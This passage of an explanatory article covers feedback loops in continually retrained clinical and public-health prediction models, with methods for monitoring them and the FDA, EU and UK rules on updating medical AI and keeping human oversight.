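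Testing can create the opposite problem. Suppose 1% of tests would come back positive in each of two districts. A model wrongly identifies district A as a hotspot, so the health department sends 4,000 of its 5,000 weekly tests there. It finds 40 cases in A and 10 in B, which seems to confirm the model. If the model retrains on these counts and the department divides its tests in the same proportion, the error persists.

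A small real difference can also grow. If 1.1% of tests are positive in A and 1% in B, and the department starts with an even split, the ratio of tests in A to tests in B rises by 10% with each weekly update. After 24 weeks it is about ten to one. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier research that found this effect in predictive policing. If a model sends police wherever they have discovered the most crime, it eventually sends them all to one of two areas, even if the areas differ only slightly.

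Dividing cases by tests would show that the hotspot is false, since the rate is 1% in both districts. But this comparison works only if the districts test similar people. If A tests anyone who turns up and B tests only the very ill, the rates will differ for that reason too.

### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this in mathematical form. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that results when people use a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on those cases:

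PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is a case, with its inputs and outcome, and ℓ is the loss. Since θ affects both the predictions and the cases, a model can reduce its loss by predicting better or by making outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call the second mechanism "steering". In medicine, if a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient may die as a result, which makes the model look accurate.

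A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has influenced produces the same model. Suppose staff in the hospital example ignore the threshold and treat a share of patients equal to the predicted risk, p. The outcome rate is then 0.4 − 0.2p, which equals p when p is one third. If the first prediction is 40%, successive retrainings give 32%, 33.6% and 33.28%, and the prediction settles at 33.3%.

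Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss has a suitable shape and a small change to the model changes the data only slightly. A strict alert threshold at 30% breaks the second condition, because lowering a prediction from 30% to 29% changes the treatment of every patient who receives that prediction. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a newer result that covers such cases, which is that many continual learning methods reach a kind of stability on average however strongly the model affects the data, though they may go through a great many versions first.

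A stable model can still be bad for patients. At the stable prediction of 33.3%, 333 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, but treating everyone would reduce that to 200.

### The outcome nobody observes

To judge the 40% prediction fairly, staff would need to know what would have happened without the extra treatment. Statisticians write Y(0) for a patient's outcome under standard care and Y(1) for the outcome with extra treatment, but only one of these outcomes happens for each patient.

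Whether the tool is useful is a separate question, because doctors would have treated some patients anyway. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) uses the notation do(D = 0) for a world in which nobody had deployed the system. If doctors would have spotted and treated 250 of the 1,000 patients on their own, the possibilities are:

| Situation | Patients treated | Patients who deteriorate |
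| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra treatment | 0 | 400 |
| Doctors without the tool | 250 | 350 |
| Doctors with the tool | 1,000 | 200 |

The prediction was about the 400, while the tool's benefit is the difference between 350 and 200. The hospital's records contain only the 200.

More records of treated patients would not show how well the treatment works. If 20% of treated patients have the outcome, their risk without treatment could have been 40% with a treatment that halves it, 20% with a treatment that does nothing, or 80% with a treatment that prevents three quarters of the harm. Data on another million treated patients would only measure the 20% more precisely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it, even if a better model exists.

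### Simulations of repeated retraining

Adam and colleagues simulated a self-fulfilling loop with records of 31,269 intensive care stays in Boston, in which about 10% of patients died. When the model wrongly predicted a death and the doctor trusted it, they assumed that the patient received palliative care and died. They then changed the recorded outcome to death and updated the model on the altered records.

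The false positive rate started at 20% and kept rising with repeated updates, even though the software reset the threshold each time to keep it at 20%. The AUROC, measured on separate patients with unaltered records, stayed about the same. The updates had raised the predicted risks without much changing the ranking of patients.

Refitting on only the past year's data was among the worst ways to update, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a new records system. Fast adaptation helps with ordinary drift, but it also gives more weight to outcomes that the model's advice has changed. False positives rose more slowly when doctors sometimes overruled the model.

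The most effective remedy was to leave every flagged patient out of the update data. This worked almost as well as removing only the false labels, which nobody could do in practice. However, it also raised the AUROC when there was no feedback loop, so some of the benefit may have had another cause. Adam and colleagues describe the exercise as a worst-case analysis, since it assumes that every wrongly flagged patient dies if the doctor trusts the model. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues later found that a variety of learning techniques could not handle such errors, and a model may eventually learn to predict its own outputs.

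Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated effective treatment using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. For their main retraining experiment, they divided the Boston records into ten periods. They trained a death-prediction model on one period, simulated its use in the next, and then retrained it. In each period, they changed a fixed share of correctly predicted deaths to survivals.

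When acting on the model's predictions prevented 5% of the predicted deaths, one round of retraining left the model with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.82 if nobody had acted on them. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of deaths, specificity was 0.27 instead of 0.44. Averaged over all the retrainings, it was 0.48 instead of 0.60, and preventing half of the predicted deaths reduced it to 0.41. The journal version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports a relative loss in specificity of 9% to 39% after one retraining.

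Another assumption may explain part of these large losses from such a small influence. The simulation also made 1% of the patients whom the model correctly predicted would survive die of neglect. Among 10,000 patients with 10% mortality, a 5% success rate would prevent about 45 deaths, while neglect would cause about 40. Those 40 patients had low predicted risk, so the threshold would have to drop a long way to catch them. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining can damage a model even without neglect, but the size of the effect probably depends on the neglect assumption.

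A tool can also damage data for future models. In another of their simulations, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, which can lead to death. Preventing half of the predicted injuries removed 185 of the 1,074 deaths from the training data for a later mortality model. That model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63.

Vaid and colleagues tried adding a marker for patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, but the models relied on it too heavily. They also tried removing those patients, but that left too few examples of the outcome. Neither remedy fully restored performance. In the journal version, they conclude that no updating method seems to work in every setting, and that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model.

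TREWS, a sepsis warning system that estimates the risk of septic shock under standard care, provides real-world evidence for the first part of the loop. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, cite studies in which its alerts made doctors more likely to order antibiotics, and to order them sooner. The studies also linked the system to fewer deaths in hospital. Any successor trained on those patients' outcomes would learn partly from data in which TREWS had already prevented some bad outcomes.

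### Monitoring untreated patients

One way to check such a model is to look only at patients who received standard care, since extra treatment did not alter their outcomes. These patients tend to have lower risks, so their overall outcome rate is misleading. Feng and colleagues therefore use a version of the CUSUM chart to compare outcomes among standard-care patients with the same predicted risk.

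This comparison is valid only if one of two assumptions holds. The first is that doctors choose whom to treat using only the prediction and other recorded information, so that untreated patients are otherwise similar to treated ones. The second is that any bias from doctors' use of unrecorded information stays the same over time.

An example with 1,000 patients, each with a predicted risk of 40%, shows why the bias must stay the same. Half are frail, with an untreated risk of 60%, and half are robust, with a risk of 20%. Frailty isn't recorded, but doctors notice it and treat 300 of the frail patients.

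| Situation | Untreated patients | Outcome rate among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 200 frail, 500 robust | 31.4% |
| Everyone's risk rises by 10 points | 200 frail, 500 robust | 41.4% |
| Risk rises, and doctors treat all the frail | 500 robust | 30.0% |

The 31.4% figure is too low, but the chart still shows the full 10-point rise if doctors' habits stay the same. If the rise coincides with doctors starting to treat every frail patient, the chart shows a slight improvement instead.

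In simulations by Feng and colleagues, when risk changed most among high-risk patients, doctors' excessive trust in the model considerably delayed detection of the change. Doctors treated nearly all of these patients, which left few untreated patients to monitor. Retraining the model also delayed alarms. After a large change in risk, the typical alarm came 80 patients later than with a locked model. After a smaller change, fewer than half of the runs with retraining produced an alarm, often because retraining had already corrected the model.

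The researchers also replayed records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. They set the chance of a false alarm at 20%. With a locked model, the chart raised an alarm in late 2020, and its statistic had begun to rise in May. With a model that retrained every ten patients, the AUROC recovered from 0.59 to 0.63 and the chart detected no loss of calibration. They used 40% of the incoming data for retraining and the rest for monitoring, because using the same patients for both would break the method's assumptions. The analysis assumed that treatment depended only on the model's score, although the doctors never saw that score.

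### Correcting for who received treatment

If the records do include frailty, staff can correct for it by giving more weight to the kinds of patient who rarely go untreated. In the example, 40% of frail patients went untreated, so each of the 200 counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 patients. Together they stand in for all 500. The corrected rate is:

(200 × 2.5 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.40

This recovers the true untreated risk only if the records contain every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, and some patients of every kind go untreated. If doctors treated all the frail patients, the records would have no untreated frail patients from whom to estimate that risk. An accurate model makes this more likely, because doctors have good reason to follow it.

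Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compare six monitoring designs in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. In their example, doctors use a model's predictions of readmission within 30 days to decide who gets a follow-up appointment. Three designs randomise the appointments with known probabilities, and three use ordinary clinical data. The predictive values in the table are the shares of positive and negative predictions that prove correct.

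| What staff monitor | Randomised appointments | Ordinary clinical data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average predictive values | Every patient must have some chance of each option | Also requires complete records of the reasons for treatment and an initial study of doctors' habits |
| Predictive values in chosen subgroups | As above, with enough patients in each subgroup | As above, with enough patients in each subgroup |
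| Overconfident predictions in any subgroup | No further assumption | Complete records of the reasons for treatment |

The designs were tested in 12 simulated settings, along with a naive chart that ignored the effect of treatment. The naive chart was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes one of the slowest. Its fast alarms could be misleading because successful appointments made the model's positive predictions look wrong even before the model's performance changed.

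Of the six designs, checking for overconfident predictions consistently detected problems best, though its result is harder to interpret than a predictive value. Randomising appointments sped up detection when risk changed among patients with an appointment but slowed it when risk changed among those without one. The researchers conclude that checking for overconfidence with ordinary data would be reasonable for this tool. But they did not simulate doctors acting on information missing from the records, which is the main danger of relying on ordinary data.

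### Randomising predictions, alerts or whole sites

Randomisation removes the need to know why doctors treat particular patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning positive and negative predictions at random, before anyone trains a model, and comparing the outcomes. Let α₀ and α₁ be the outcome rates in the two groups. For the usual 5% significance level, they estimate the minimum number of people in each group as:

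N = 3.841 × (2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²) / (2(α₀ − α₁)²)

This gives 41 people per group for rates of 40% and 20%, and 1,573 per group for rates of 10% and 8%. At these sizes, the test would detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly twice as many people, so a small hospital might never detect a modest effect. The method also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone.

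Random predictions would be hard to justify for sepsis. A hospital could instead keep the real predictions and withhold alerts for a random tenth of flagged patients, whom doctors would still be free to treat. In the earlier example, 35% of these patients would deteriorate, compared with 20% of those with alerts. With 100 patients in one group and 900 in the other, the hospital would have roughly an 85% chance of detecting the difference. It could also use the outcomes of the group without alerts for retraining, since the tool had not influenced them.

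Alerts for one patient can affect another, for example if doctors learn to recognise the warning signs. Randomising whole wards, hospitals or counties reduces this problem but requires many of them. In a staggered release, every site eventually gets the tool, in random order, and the sites still waiting form the comparison group. Researchers must then separate the tool's effect from changes over time, such as the start of flu season. Infections also cross county borders, so a county without the tool might still benefit from its neighbour's response.

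The comparison should specify how people use the tool. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) distinguishes care without a model from four ways of using one. Doctors may follow the model's recommendations strictly or modify them, and the hospital may or may not be able to carry out every treatment they choose. A tool could fail in a trial because its predictions were poor or because there weren't enough nurses to respond.

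An agency can't give a forecast to half a state and keep the other half from hearing about it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) suggests making a separate forecast for each possible response. If officials act whenever the forecast probability of a surge is above 50%, and their measures always work, a forecast above 50% prevents the surge and a lower one allows it, so no single forecast can be right. A forecast that there will be a surge without measures and no surge with them is right whether or not officials act.

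This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the listed measures. If a frightening headline keeps people at home, the "without measures" forecast may still be wrong. Only one of the two forecasts can be compared with what happens, and Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules don't generally reward correct forecasts in this situation. They also mention the simpler approach of forecasting only a short time ahead, before new measures can have much effect. That makes accuracy easier to judge but leaves officials less time to act.

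### Is it ethical to withhold an alert?

If the alerts work, withholding them harms people. In the example, 100 patients without alerts would have about 15 more deteriorations than with them. Adam and colleagues also argue that hospitals would not accept randomisation, because doctors may stop trusting a tool that treats two similar patients differently. Randomising by ward would make such inconsistencies less visible but would need more patients.

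Alerts can also do harm by leading to unnecessary antibiotics or taking nurses away from sicker patients, and a self-adaptive tool that once helped may have stopped helping. If retraining switched off the alerts in the example without anyone noticing, there would be 150 extra deteriorations per 1,000 patients. Giving everyone a tool when nobody knows whether it helps is also an experiment, but it has no comparison group.

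The case for randomising is therefore strongest for a new tool with no proven benefit, especially if some wards have to wait anyway because the hospital can't train all its staff at once. It is much weaker for a tool that has already reduced deaths. In that case, the hospital could randomise patients between the old version and the new one, so that everyone still gets alerts. This would show which version leads to better outcomes, but not what would happen without either.

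A hospital could also limit randomisation to patients close to the alert threshold, where the benefit is most doubtful, but the results would provide little evidence about patients at very high risk. Feng and colleagues simulated another compromise, in which patients are more likely to be assigned the recommended treatment but still have some chance of receiving the alternative.

The loss is smaller for the testing hotspots. The department could send 500 of its 5,000 weekly tests to randomly chosen people across both districts, so that it could keep checking whether A was still a hotspot. If A really had a rate of 2% and B 1%, splitting those 500 tests evenly would find two or three fewer cases a week than sending them all to A.

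## What the law requires of models that change

Developers can test a changing model in all these ways, but many will do so only if someone requires it. A medical device regulator usually requires testing for a sepsis score sold to hospitals, but usually nobody outside a health department requires it for the department's own outbreak forecast.

### Which systems the device rules cover

Under US law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. One example is eCART, which continuously estimates a hospital patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care. FDA cleared eCART through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to Medical Device Network, FDA based the clearance on data from nearly two million hospitalisations at 21 hospitals.

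FDA regulates only some of the AI used in health care, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Congress has excluded software for the administrative support of health care facilities, including software for population health management. It has also excluded some tools that advise doctors, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. A model that keeps changing and whose scores can't be explained would have trouble meeting that condition.

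A state's forecast of flu admissions is usually not a medical device, because it estimates a total and doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. Whether a model is a device can depend on how it is used. Using the Perth hospital's admission model to plan beds looks like administration, but if a US hospital used the same scores to decide which children to admit, the software might well be a device.

Models that hospitals build for themselves are harder to place. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of FDA, for a separate law on models that academic medical centres develop and use. Gottlieb argues that such models should neither face the rules for commercial devices nor go unregulated. (RAPS is the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.)

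A medical device maker has to check updates to its device, and FDA can demand to see the evidence. If a health department's forecasting model retrains itself every Wednesday, no regulator reviews the new version. CDC's forecasting challenges provide an outside check, but they are voluntary. A 2025 White House budget office memorandum requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use and monitor it afterwards. It doesn't bind state health departments, which have to set such conditions in their own policies and contracts.

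### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

A company normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. FDA aims to decide most 510(k) applications within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. If a company retrained its model monthly and every version needed clearance, FDA would decide on January's version around April, when three newer versions would also be awaiting review.

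A predetermined change control plan avoids this by having FDA review the changes before the maker carries them out. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress wrote them into law. FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends three parts:

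1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. It also states whether people or software will install the change, and whether every customer will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the results that an update must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

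The changes have to be specific enough to test. "Improve the model with new data" would be too vague, whereas "retrain every quarter on the same 40 inputs" might be acceptable. The updated device must also keep its intended use.

Suppose FDA has cleared a sepsis score for adults, with a plan for quarterly retraining and a minimum sensitivity of 80%:

| What the maker wants to do | What happens |
| --- | --- |
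| Release a retrained version that passes every test in the plan | No new review |
| Release a retrained version with a sensitivity of 78% | The plan doesn't allow it |
| Lower the minimum to 75% | Normally a new review, because the plan itself would change |
| Offer the score for children | A new review |
| Correct a spelling mistake on the screen | No new review, with or without a plan |

Congress included one safeguard against bio-creep. To show that a new product is equivalent to an existing one, a company must compare it with the version that FDA reviewed, not a later version released under a plan. This stops performance losses from passing from one product to the next. Losses can still add up within a single product unless the plan holds every update to a fixed standard, such as the 80% minimum in the example.

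### Continual learning and the plans in use

FDA's guidance covers updates that software installs automatically, so it doesn't rule out continual learning, but there appears to be no publicly documented example of an FDA-authorised device that updates itself after each patient. The update plans it describes suit numbered versions much better, because a maker can test each version before releasing it. A model that changes with every patient would need an automatic test that could reject a bad change immediately.

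Most makers of AI devices don't use even versioned plans, according to research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis, reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers called this a "missed opportunity" to improve performance. It also means there is little experience from which to judge whether the plans work.

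### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text or other content, makes it harder to define a change. A model can answer the same question differently on different days, and a device's maker may not control the language model it is built on. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on August 18, 2026, asking for advice on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reported afterwards that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

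The paper creates no rules. FDA's page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for monitoring devices after release might need them, while those for development and review before release appear to fit existing processes.

FDA suggests judging risk on two scales. The first is what the software does, with four levels: it informs, directs someone towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The second is how much harm a wrong output could cause. A tool that summarises a sepsis patient's notes would be low on the first scale, and one that ordered antibiotics by itself would be at the top. Covington points out that FDA doesn't explain in the paper how much evidence each combination would require, or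 which tools count as devices.

For review before release, FDA draws on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its knowledge, analysis and safety. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by having clinicians judge the device's answers or by running it on current patients without showing staff the output (shadow deployment). Lenz considers these methods reasonable but notes that the paper doesn't address how a maker should set pass marks for software whose answers vary.

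The comparison with doctors is limited because a vendor can replace a language model overnight, even after the model has been tested. FDA therefore asks how device makers could detect and respond to changes in another company's model. Under one proposal, model developers could voluntarily file information with the agency for device makers to refer to. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

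The most important question for self-adaptive systems is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The paper suggests repeating the benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of the output, and watching for falling performance. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* adds that the monitoring may need to cover the underlying model as well as the maker's own model. FDA's quality rules require new checks when a maker changes a design, but Lenz notes that a generative device could drift without any distinct change to trigger them. FDA has offered a similar exchange of certainty before release for monitoring afterwards with other devices, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to go through with it.

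### What the comments disagreed about

The FDA received more than 500 comments offering widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is about responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care provider groups want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of their tools, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, a telehealth group, also asked for manufacturers to be held accountable, and for change control plans and supervised trial schemes run by federal and state governments.

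The providers have a good argument about responsibility, since a small clinic can't inspect a language model. But a maker isn't a neutral judge of its product, even if it knows the product well, and only the clinic can see how its staff use the tool.

Another dispute is about how far regulation should reach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two risk scales, with refinements, but warns that a badly calibrated system could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber also wants FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device.

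Similar arguments had come up a year earlier, when FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, which argued that existing quality rules require makers to handle complaints and monitor their products. Hospitals wanted more oversight, and the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) suggested that FDA could require monitoring in proportion to a device's risk.

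FDA's incident form has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but, as the American Hospital Association pointed out, none for a model that has become less stable or now serves a different population. A complaint system works when a pump stops, but it works badly when a model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, because staff rarely learn that the model would have caught a particular missed case the year before.

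Formal rules may be years away. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. Covington notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance followed several years later.

### The ECRI monitoring contract

The FDA is also paying for monitoring that doesn't depend on device makers. On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026), a US nonprofit focused on healthcare safety, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference two weeks earlier. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. ECRI had also begun accepting reports of AI problems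 through its existing network for reporting device faults.

*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes an advisory group of US hospitals, 12 months of data from devices in use, and public dashboards. ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory, according to a Taiwanese news report, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026).

The current system most lacks independent tests, but the project won't produce them quickly. Hospitals can join until March 2027. If the 12 months of data collection start only then, the first full set of data will be ready in spring 2028. FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, so the project can probably study only a small share of them closely. Yesil describes the project as infrastructure, not enforcement. For a self-adaptive device, the dashboards would also need to show which version produced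 each result.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with continual learning more directly than US law does. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that EU device law requires an outside body to assess, and systems for uses on a separate list, which includes emergency patient triage but not outbreak forecasting.

Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops. This rule clearly covers the false testing hotspot, which began with a wrong prediction. It applies less clearly to the hospital alert that retraining switched off, because the original prediction was correct. A developer could argue that no biased output had entered the loop, even though the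 effect on patients was just as serious.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a maker substantially modifies a high-risk system. For a system that continues to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the maker specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, but the Act doesn't prescribe their three-part structure.

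Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs of trouble, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties mostly concern the system in use. For example, a nurse who can override an alert may have no way to know that an overnight update made the alerts less reliable.

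The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. Anyone planning a release should therefore check the current consolidated text to see which date applies and whether the articles still cover medical devices.

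### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Medical AI there comes under general device regulations from 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. In 2023 the MHRA, FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for change control plans. A plan should, for example, be limited to specific changes and based on evidence. The principles are advisory, so following them doesn't by itself entitle a company to release an update without review.

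The UK has put more emphasis on monitoring devices in use. Since June 2025, makers have had more detailed duties to collect safety data after release. The MHRA is also working with a few companies on regulatory problems through a trial scheme called AI Airlock before it writes general rules. The health service can add its own conditions. Yesil reports draft guidance that would limit five AI tools for prostate imaging to a two-year trial instead of full adoption. American and British regulators discussed their plans for generative AI together in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

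Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US are all moving oversight of medical AI from approval into real-world use, and argues that this will help patients only if governments enforce and fund the monitoring.

### Should regulators approve updates in advance?

One argument for advance plans is that delaying updates can also harm patients. In Perth, bed forecasts were much less accurate without retraining than with monthly updates. A rule that made every update wait for months would encourage companies to leave old models in place. Plans also make companies choose their tests before they know the results, so it is harder to pick whichever measure makes a new version look good.

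The case against them is that FDA reviews the protocol once, and the maker then usually chooses the test patients, runs the test and decides whether each update has passed. Even a maker acting in good faith may reuse the same test data until a version passes by luck. The regulator may also have little evidence about the version it approved. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that of 1,357 authorised AI devices, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death or readmission. An assurance that later versions will be no worse than the first is less useful if nobody knows whether the first helped patients.

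The Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) notes that under Section 522 of the main US law on medical devices, FDA may order a maker to collect and analyse data on a product already on the market. The think tank recommends closer inspection of devices whose outputs have raised objective concerns. But someone has to notice those concerns first, and Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, has said that the agency can't oversee AI on its own after release.

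Advance plans seem better than either reviewing every update or leaving models unchanged, as long as the updates come in numbered versions. FDA could fix many of the protocols' weaknesses by requiring fresh test data, a permanent comparison with the original version and public results for each update. The case for advance plans is much weaker with continual learning, because patients would receive each new version's predictions before anyone had tested it.

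## The human oversight a public health agency needs

Whatever the law requires, someone at the agency has to notice when an update goes wrong and be able to undo it. The EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system, and *Beyond Automation* points out that they also need enough time and information to do so.

With a self-adaptive system, people must also be able to stop the next update and restore an earlier version. An epidemiologist who can override Wednesday's forecast but can't stop the update may face the same error a week later. An agency can check that its staff can do these things by asking whoever is on duty to try each one on a quiet day. The agency might find, for example, that restoring last week's version requires a vendor whose office is closed at weekends.

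### Approving outputs, versions or limits

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains three common terms for the human role. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. When the system changes, the agency must also decide whether people approve each output, each version, or the limits within which updates run automatically.

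Having a person approve each output can catch errors from any cause, including a bad update, faulty data or an event unlike any in the model's training data. This suits outputs that are important, few and produced slowly enough for someone to read. Reviewing fifty state forecasts a week at five minutes each would take about four hours. But a reviewer who reads one forecast at a time is unlikely to notice that the model has become slightly worse for older patients.

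Testing each version can reveal that kind of decline. Version approval works best when outcomes arrive faster than new versions do, as at the Perth children's hospital. It offers little protection against a data fault that starts after approval.

When a system updates too often for people to check each change, the only practical choice is to approve limits on the changes. People can also set these limits calmly, before an emergency. This approach suits systems with quick, reliable labels, automatic tests and outputs that staff can easily correct. The limits must cover the total change as well as each step. If each update may raise every patient's risk by at most 0.2 on the logit scale, one update could raise a 20% risk to 23%, which seems harmless, but ten in the same direction could raise it to 65%.

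A health department could combine these three kinds of oversight by letting weekly refits run within limits, requiring approval for a new data source or language model, and having an epidemiologist read every forecast before publication.

### Too many alerts to read

In disease surveillance, people soon can't read every output. If software checks 1,000 data series a day with a 1% false-alarm rate, it produces about ten false alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes an hour and 40 minutes. If two real events also occur each week and the software catches both, only 2 of the week's 72 alerts are real. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 97% of the time, which makes careful reading hard to sustain.

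*What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?* describes the national platform for monitoring emergency department visits, which produced about 35,000 alerts a week. At five minutes per alert, reading them all would take 73 full-time staff. Practitioners frequently ignored the alerts altogether, and many states lacked the resources to pass them to local departments for review.

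Raising the threshold reduces the workload but misses more outbreaks. If daily counts follow a normal distribution and an outbreak raises them by three standard deviations, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would detect it on the first day about 75% of the time. A 0.1% rate would produce only one false alert a day across the 1,000 series, but the chance of first-day detection would fall to 46%. *Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that analysing a week of data at once improves this trade-off but requires waiting for the week's data.

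Areas with small populations need different alert settings. If a rural county averages one overdose visit every ten days, a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations above the mean is about 0.9 visits a day, so every visit triggers an alert. The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE) suggests setting a minimum count for such areas. It also recommends comparing each count with those from a long enough period, such as 84 days, and allowing for the day of the week.

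### How Delphi replaced alerts with a ranking

The Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University collects health data from across the United States for health officials, modellers and journalists. It used to have its own alerting system. Delphi's *Alerting Systems are Incompatible with Modern Public Health Data Monitoring* (2024) explains that one formula for setting thresholds missed important events in series it didn't suit. Adjusting hundreds of signals by hand was tedious, and the group turned the alerts off.

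Delphi now ranks data points instead, using a method called Outshines, which *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams* (2024) describes. A statistical test first measures how unusual each point is for its own series. Outshines then ranks the results across all series. It uses the relations between series, such as those for a county and its state, and extreme value analysis, which deals with the largest values in a sample. Reviewers start at the top of the list and stop when they run out of time or the remaining points look uninteresting.

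Joshi, Gormley and colleagues report in *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* how the full system worked in practice on up to 5 million data points a day. Each row has a map and a graph, and reviewers can add the data for neighbouring areas. They record the type and severity of each event they find, and can link several events into a larger one, such as repeated rises in respiratory illness across Puerto Rico.

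Delphi has three data reviewers. Over three months, the team added filters, then displays showing where unusual points were concentrated, then a display showing how the scores changed as data were revised. The reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as with a manual dashboard and five times as fast as with an earlier ranking prototype. They recorded up to 49 events per session, compared with one or two on the dashboard.

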